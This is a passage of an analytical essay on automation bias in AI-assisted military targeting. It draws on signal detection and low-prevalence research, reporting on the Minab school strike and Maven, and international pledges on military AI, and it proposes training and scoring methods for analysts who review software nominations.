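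The benefit depends on what commanders do with the time saved. Suppose that the full check takes 10 minutes, but the list doubles to 200 nominations, 20 of them wrong, and the team still has only 1,000 minutes. It can now fully check about 57 nominations, and will catch about 9.4 errors and miss 10.6, compared with 5.3 missed before it had the faster tool. The pace of the strikes on Iran suggests that commanders used at least part of the time saved to hit more targets.

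Errors may not be spread at random, so experience could help analysts find them. If experienced analysts can sense which nominations are doubtful, and the 28 they pick for full checks include 6 of the 10 errors, they will catch 6.6 errors in total, almost as many as with double the time. If they instead pick the nominations with low confidence scores, and the software gives high scores to most of its errors, those 28 might include only one error. They would then catch 3.6 in total, fewer than if they had picked at random.

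### Other work at the same time

Parasuraman and Manzey expected complacency to appear when several tasks compete for attention, and later summaries of the medical literature broadly agree. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several things at once, and their shift is ending. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* links automation bias to higher cognitive load, the amount a person has to keep in mind and process.

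*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested whether complex tasks and interruptions increase automation bias. Participants prescribed with software that sometimes failed to flag an error and sometimes gave a wrong alert. They made both omission and commission errors but, contrary to expectation, no more of either when the tasks were complex or someone interrupted them. People who already rely on an aid in easy conditions may have little room to rely on it more, or the extra load may have been too light.

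The difficulty of a judgment may matter more than how busy the person is. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sought an automated aid's help more often on difficult tasks, and the aid influenced them more. The evidence that busy analysts will defer to software is therefore weaker than it sounds. Other work still takes up their time, however, and the time budget shows the possible consequences.

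### Errors too rare to expect

Psychologists have studied how well people find rare things by asking them to search images for an item, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, and varying how often it is present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first such experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7 per cent of the items when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An analyst checking nominations is also looking for something rare, an error by the software.

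Training does not make people immune to the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

One explanation is that people who seldom find anything become less ready to report a find, which researchers call a criterion shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of how feedback affects this shift. The shift can reduce the share of errors an analyst catches without any loss of skill. Analyst A from the earlier example caught 8 of 10 wrong nominations while rejecting a tenth of the right ones. Suppose the software improves until only one nomination in a hundred is wrong. If A weighs the two kinds of mistake as before, signal detection theory implies A should now reject only about 1 per cent of the right nominations.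 With the same d′ of 2.1, A will then catch about 40 per cent of the wrong ones instead of 80 per cent.

Better software is still safer in this example. Among 1,000 nominations, A would originally have missed 20 of 100 errors, and would now miss about 6 of 10. But A now catches only about four errors in ten, so a commander who assumes that the analyst still catches four in five will be mistaken.

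Mind wandering is another explanation for missed rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for items that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones. If the same is true of analysts, teaching them to distrust the software won't help much, because a sceptical analyst's attention can still wander.

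Most remedies for missing rare items have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one helped people find more rare items, which was inserting bursts of trials in which the item was common and people learned whether they were right. Planting known errors in an analyst's queue applies the same idea, but the bursts also increased false alarms, which for analysts would mean rejecting more correct nominations. Rewards can reduce the tendency to miss rare items, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* rarity influenced people more than reward did. Telling analysts how much a wrong strike matters may therefore help less than the stakes would suggest.

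### Finding out whether the target was valid

An analyst's expectations of the software depend on the errors the analyst learns about. Suppose an analyst approves 500 nominations, 25 of which are wrong, and hears about only one. The software will seem to be wrong 0.2 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 5 per cent. Trust lost after one known failure could recover while other errors go unreported, as it did over about 20 correct diagnoses in the Berlin experiment.

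Exercises provide much better feedback. Probasco recounts that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. The corps tested new versions of the software in exercises on a 90-day cycle. Soldiers gain useful experience with the system this way, but they have practice targets and developers nearby.

In combat, analysts may never find out whether they were right. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two farm labourers and severely injured a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026.

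The inquiry into the Minab school strike has also been slow. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the Bloomberg account in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, an official told CNN in a report that KEYT carried. In October, anonymous sources said that senior officials meant to hold the report back until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing. O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* on 26 November that the findings remained unreleased.

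Analysts may have received a classified account before the public did. But US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the war, before the findings reached Central Command. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards.

Feedback from strikes is also one-sided, because it can show analysts when they were too trusting but never when they were too sceptical.

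### Commanders who want targets

Before the Minab strike, commanders may have overridden scepticism about the intelligence. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three anonymous sources said senior officials had received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the target-development platform. If this is correct, people overrode a sound warning from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias.

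Bloomberg's anonymous officials also blamed the rush, but they described overreliance as well, with some staff expecting Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If staff missed the school because nothing on the screen flagged it, they made an omission error. Both accounts could be true, because staff may have assumed the software would compare old and new images, which is different from alerting them to the age of a record. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. The Pentagon has not yet published its findings, and anonymous testimony can't establish how much each failure contributed.

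Analysts can face pressure for output without anyone giving an improper order. Holding up a target to wait for a new image causes a delay that everyone can see, whereas approving a wrong target may never be recognised as a mistake. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that an excessive focus on how many targets forces strike had got in the way of wider American aims. He was criticising strategy, but measuring success by that count would also reward analysts for approving nominations.

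The pressure may grow as a campaign continues. Cooper reportedly warned in July that US forces had used up most of their target list in Iran. If commanders then ask for more targets, the software may have to propose weaker candidates, and the share of wrong ones could rise just after a long run of good ones. No published figures show whether this happened.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, who works with AI in the US Army, disputes the idea that strikes go ahead without meaningful review. In Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), he writes that analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. But he worries that reviewers will increasingly confirm the model's reasoning when they should challenge it. He describes what doctrine requires, while the dispute over Minab is about whether people had the time and permission to do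 it.

Commanders can change these conditions. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security, but that militaries have unusual control over how their people train and work. An army can order analysts to stop when a record is too old, and can decide that the delay won't count against anyone's evaluation.

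### When there is nothing independent to check

Even an expert with plenty of time can't check a nomination without evidence that could contradict it. Suppose 10 per cent of nominations are wrong, and an independent image would contradict 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. If the image agrees with a nomination, the chance that the nomination is wrong falls to about 2 per cent. A second source that only repeats the software's record leaves the chance at 10 per cent, however carefully the analyst reads it.

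Something like this may have happened at Minab. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's report, says that an analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Newer imagery and public information about the school were available to anyone who had the time to look for them.

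In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a problem related to automation bias. In his account, automation bias occurs when a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the other possibilities, so the commander can only approve or reject the one on the screen. Teaching people to weigh their options more sceptically doesn't help if they never see the options.

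Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must show rival explanations, alternative targets or the uncertainty in its output. He would also hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and make it as easy to question a target as to approve it. He admits that such measures can take extra time, and that people under pressure will find ways around them.

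The best reply to the concern that software hides options from commanders is that nobody ever saw all of them. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of imagery from its satellites. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went unwatched. Most of what software now filters out would therefore never have reached a commander. Maven also puts many sources on one map, so an analyst may find a second source sooner than by consulting several separate systems.

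This reply is right about the past, but it doesn't remove the problem. Analysts who collected the data themselves probably had some idea of what they had not looked at, whereas a finished nomination can hide those gaps. One model may also make the same mistake in every unit that uses it, while different people tend to overlook different things. Talbert identifies the danger that good options will disappear but does not estimate how often they do.

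His own example shows that a skilled analyst can still catch what an AI system misses. In a training exercise, the system was monitoring hotel cameras for a man who slipped out of a side exit in a simple disguise. It gave that camera a low priority and ranked more confident matches from other cameras above it. When another sensor indicated that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Besides skill, the analyst needed a reason to doubt the system, access to the original video and enough time to watch it.

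## What targeteer training requires now, and what it would have to add

The analyst who rewound the hotel footage had a reason to doubt the system. Many governments have promised to train users of military AI to recognise reasons for doubt, but their rules are vague about what the training should cover.

### What governments have promised

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States unveiled in February 2023, contains the most direct promise. Under paragraph G, states should train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use. The training should help them understand what a system can and can't do, judge its output in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues' West Point study.

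The Declaration is not legally binding, but Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that it covers both weapons and software that supports decisions or fuses intelligence. It therefore applies to machine nominations. Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks, an Army legal adviser, write that understanding a system will in itself reduce the risk of automation bias. The experiments give less reason for confidence. The pilots in the fire trial knew what evidence a diagnosis required, and the doctors in Pakistan had taken 20 hours of lessons on AI, but both groups still showed automation bias. A state could fulfil paragraph G with lectures while its analysts still accepted almost as many wrong nominations as before.

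A UN group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Under its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states should train operators and their chain of command, and take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". In May 2025 the experts had proposed measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. The removal of "detect" may be only editorial, but to detect the bias a state would have to measure how often its operators accept wrong output. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, welcomed the paragraph on automation bias and urged states to discuss which measures could prevent it.

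The December draft also provides for realistic simulations, but as part of testing the weapon, so a state could run them without checking whether its operators notice errors. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep a later version of this provision, which called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" (ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)).

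The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December wording therefore may not match the final text. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. In November the review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

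Even a binding agreement might not help targeting analysts, because the December draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. That definition excludes software that proposes a target and leaves the decision to people.

The Cove article compares several national policies, which also set broad standards. US Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The British standard is "appropriate human oversight". Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful, consistent with stated values and subject to proportionate controls, but it does not define how a commander who has 90 seconds to decide should handle a machine's recommendation. According to the article, Australian commanders in practice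 work to whatever standard a coalition partner has built into the software.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's staff school, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that officers who train with AI must also train against overreliance on it. They note that an Army guide to data literacy already lists automation among seven biases, though a list teaches officers only that the bias exists. Kahn and colleagues describe how West Point takes cadets from basic concepts to applied work with AI, but they don't mention any practice with targets that a machine has wrongly nominated. Targeting courses may include such practice in material that isn't public, but neither the Declaration nor the December draft requires it.

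### Cases to rehearse

A stronger programme would begin with practice on the software's mistakes, since experiencing an aid's failures made the Berlin students check more. Army instructors did something similar when they added the 2003 shootings to Patriot training. Practice with one kind of failure may not protect people against another, so analysts need to practise with each of the main kinds of error in nominations.

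| Failure | Practice case | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | The software labels a road-building firm's trucks as a military convoy | The original image in full detail |
| Outdated location | The convoy was real but left two days ago | The time of the image, and a newer one |
| Misread function | A former barracks is now a school | Recent images of people using the site, and public records |
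| Unflagged civilians | The list of nearby civilian sites leaves out a clinic | The analyst's own search of the surrounding area |

Each faulty case needs a sound one that looks just as odd. If every truck under netting turns out to be civilian, trainees will learn to reject anything under netting. Adding a real convoy that uses borrowed civilian trucks forces them to look for evidence that separates the two.

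The cases should also come from the region where the analysts will work. According to ARI, an American advocacy group, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do worse on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different. Its mistakes there will also differ, so a course built around its mistakes on Houston images could teach analysts to watch for the wrong ones.

Early practice sessions should include many wrong nominations. If only one case in a hundred were wrong, a trainee who worked through 60 would have a 55 per cent chance of seeing no errors. An instructor could make one case in five wrong, tell trainees that this is far above the rate they should expect at work, and lengthen the runs of correct nominations in later sessions. After each case, trainees should learn the answer and see which piece of evidence would have settled it. They should also discuss what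 the different failures have in common, because players of the missing-neighbour game improved even on forms of confirmation bias that the game did not cover.

### Judging before the software does

In most practice cases, analysts should see the place and the raw evidence and record what they think is there before they see the software's identification. The German dermatologists answered first and rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one. An analyst might still treat a place's appearance in the queue as a clue, so the instructor should mix in places the software did not nominate.

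The dermatologists also kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right. An analyst who disagrees with the software could therefore be required to name a piece of evidence that would show which is right, and to look at it before deciding. This extra step is a guess about what would help, so a trial should compare judging first with and without it.

An instructor can also use the two recorded answers to work out what kind of help each analyst needs. An analyst who correctly saw builders' trucks and then accepted the software's answer of "convoy" was misled by the software and needs more practice with its failures. One who mistook the trucks for a convoy from the start probably needs more training in reading imagery. An analyst who mistook a real convoy for builders' trucks and refused to change their answer may be too suspicious of the software, or too sure of themselves.

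Ringquist and Thompson give another reason for making analysts judge for themselves. Following Aristotle, they argue that people acquire practical judgment by exercising it, so officers who keep deferring to software will lose it. They also warn that officers who routinely ignore useful tools may lack prudence. Their argument is philosophical and has no experimental support, but it fits the older worry that unused skills decay.

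One drill proposed on The Cove would work against independent judgment. The operator reads out the software's recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising a strike. Knowing the model and the data source is useful, but the commander also hears the software's recommendation before forming an opinion.

In a better proposal from the article, the legal officer asks whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on the evidence held "independent of the AI". The article also suggests a second authority for the riskiest strikes. Since Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, the second authority should examine the evidence without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion.

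### How to score an analyst

Instructors should record separately how many wrong nominations an analyst rejects and how many right ones the analyst accepts. They can then estimate how the analyst would perform on live nominations. Suppose an analyst rejects 80 per cent of wrong nominations and accepts 90 per cent of right ones, and that 2 per cent of live nominations are wrong. Out of 1,000, the analyst would reject 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 98 of the 980 right ones. The commander should expect 114 rejections, of which about one in seven would be justified. The analyst would probably reject a smaller share of wrong nominations in live work than in training, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

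Whether 98 needless rejections are tolerable depends on what happens to a target after it is rejected. Dropping a valid target does more harm than ordering another image of it. Analysts should therefore be able to hold a nomination until they get a particular piece of evidence, which is often the right decision in practice. If every hold earned credit, they could score well by holding everything. To prevent this, the instructor could give credit only when the requested evidence would have settled the case, and limit the number of requests, as a real shortage of sensors would.

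A short test cannot measure one person's skill precisely. An analyst who catches 16 of 20 wrong nominations could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). With only five cases of each failure type, an instructor could not tell whether that analyst was weak at spotting outdated locations or just unlucky. Twenty analysts who each judged five cases of every type would make 100 decisions per type. If they caught 80 of one type, the interval would run from about 71 to 87 per cent, or somewhat wider if the analysts varied a lot in skill. That is precise enough for a unit to see which failures to practise more.

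The unit could evaluate the programme with the staggered trial suggested earlier for West Point, using new cases, and repeat the test months later.

### New software, new mistakes

Software updates can make an analyst's experience misleading. Suppose an analyst has learned that a classifier mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks. If the developers fix that fault, the analyst may keep rejecting correct identifications of fuel trucks and miss the new version's errors.

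In its 2023 recall, Tesla sent new driver-assistance software to two million cars, with extra warnings to keep drivers attentive. Kahn and colleagues note in their CSET report that Tesla provided an optional text summary but no training or certification. They recommend that organisations set qualification standards for users and revise their policies as the technology changes. For analysts, a qualification should include a practical test on the current version of their software.

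Before releasing an update, a unit could test it on stored cases with known answers and turn any new mistakes the software makes into practice cases. The article on The Cove raises the question of whether lawyers should review targeting software again whenever developers update, retrain or replace the model. The same changes could also trigger retraining for targeteers. To show how suddenly a supplier can change, the article cites the US government's termination of Anthropic's federal contract in February 2026, which led to a court fight.

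The 18th Airborne Corps tested new versions of its software every 90 days. If analysts practised on 30 cases of 10 minutes each for every new version, each analyst would spend five hours per version and 20 hours a year, which is about 1 per cent of a normal working year.

### Planting errors in live work

In a training session, analysts know that someone is testing them. Airports avoid this problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports or misses the threat, a message explains that it was a test and whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get prompt feedback, and managers can measure how many threats screeners find during ordinary shifts.

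The experiments on rare targets suggest that planted errors would help analysts catch more real ones, but at the cost of more needless rejections.

The hypothetical analyst A, whose d′ is 2.1, reviews 1,000 nominations, of which 10 are wrong. Suppose the unit adds 42 planted errors, raising the share of wrong nominations to about 5 per cent, and A adjusts to the new rate as signal detection theory implies.

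| Result | No planted errors | 42 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors caught (of 10) | about 4 | about 7 |
| Right nominations rejected (of 990) | about 8 | about 50 |
| Planted errors approved (of 42) | none planted | about 13 |

A is now more willing to reject nominations but no better at telling wrong ones from right ones. A catches three more real errors but also needlessly rejects about 40 more nominations. That may be worthwhile if each rejection leads to a second look, but not if it means losing the target. Feedback might also improve A's ability to tell wrong nominations from right ones (d′), but only if the planted errors resemble the software's real ones.

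The 13 approved planted targets are the main danger. Each approval starts to move a false folder towards a strike decision, and real people may live at its coordinates. A screener who misses a test image puts nobody in danger, because the bag never held a gun.

A unit would therefore need a technical block that keeps every planted folder in the analyst's queue, whatever the analyst decides. Before any target list goes forward, a separate officer should check that every planted folder added has been removed. The block and this count must not rely on the same database, or one fault could defeat both. The software should reveal the plant immediately after the analyst decides. No planted record should enter a shared database, where it could be forgotten and mislead another unit years later, much as old data may have done at Minab.

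Some errors should never be planted in live work. To imitate an omission error, an instructor would have to remove a clinic from a real target's list of civilian sites, and if the analyst missed the omission, a strike could kill the people inside. Analysts should practise these cases only with invented or closed target folders. Dynamic targeting is also a poor place for planted errors, because a crew may pass coordinates by radio before anyone can withdraw them.

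A safer start would be a separate queue of closed cases, which analysts work through during ordinary shifts. They would know these cases could not lead to a strike, so the unit would learn less about their everyday vigilance, but they would still get regular practice and feedback. A unit should consider planting errors among live nominations only after it has run such a queue for months and repeatedly tried to break its own safeguards.

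### Why a unit might resist

The twenty hours a year are only part of the work, because someone also has to build the cases, establish the right answers and maintain the safeguards. During a long air campaign, those people may have no time to spare. Training also shouldn't reduce the time for live checks, because in the time budget worked out earlier, adding minutes led to more errors being caught than improving the checking did. Instructors could save labour by reusing real mistakes. The Cove's article proposes an after-action record for each AI-derived strike, naming the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. Instructors could turn those records into cases with little extra research, provided that someone had established afterwards what the target was.

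Analysts may learn to recognise planted errors by an unusual file name or an image that looks slightly edited. They would then score well without getting any better at finding real errors. Mistakes the software actually made, left unaltered, are harder to recognise as plants than invented ones. The unit could also ask analysts after a shift to guess which cases were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the instructor needs new material.

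Repeated staged failures could also make analysts distrust every nomination. The instructor would see this early in the separate score for correct nominations. If an analyst starts rejecting more of them without catching more wrong ones, the instructor should add more sound cases and tell the analyst how often the software has been right. Telling analysts only about its failures would be the reverse of the Army's mistake with Patriot.

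Secrecy is a harder problem when the software belongs to an ally or a contractor. In the scenario on The Cove, an Australian commander has to act on a recommendation from a partner's model, built on intelligence from people the commander has never met. Türkiye insisted at the UN that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Instructors need only examples of wrong output, and a unit can collect some by running the software on its own cases with known answers. ARI wants Congress to make suppliers document known failure modes before the Pentagon awards a contract. Instructors would then know which kinds of error to look for.

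Commanders who reward speed could undo all of this. Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed", and an analyst who delays a list may be marked down for it in the next evaluation. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages, with waivers and exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive tap on a button, but an analyst could hardly open an image in that time. The Cove's article ends by reminding officers that they can say no. They can, but the most junior person in the chain is left to take the risk of refusing. A commander could share that risk by evaluating analysts on both of their scores and publishing the number of justified holds alongside the number of targets approved.
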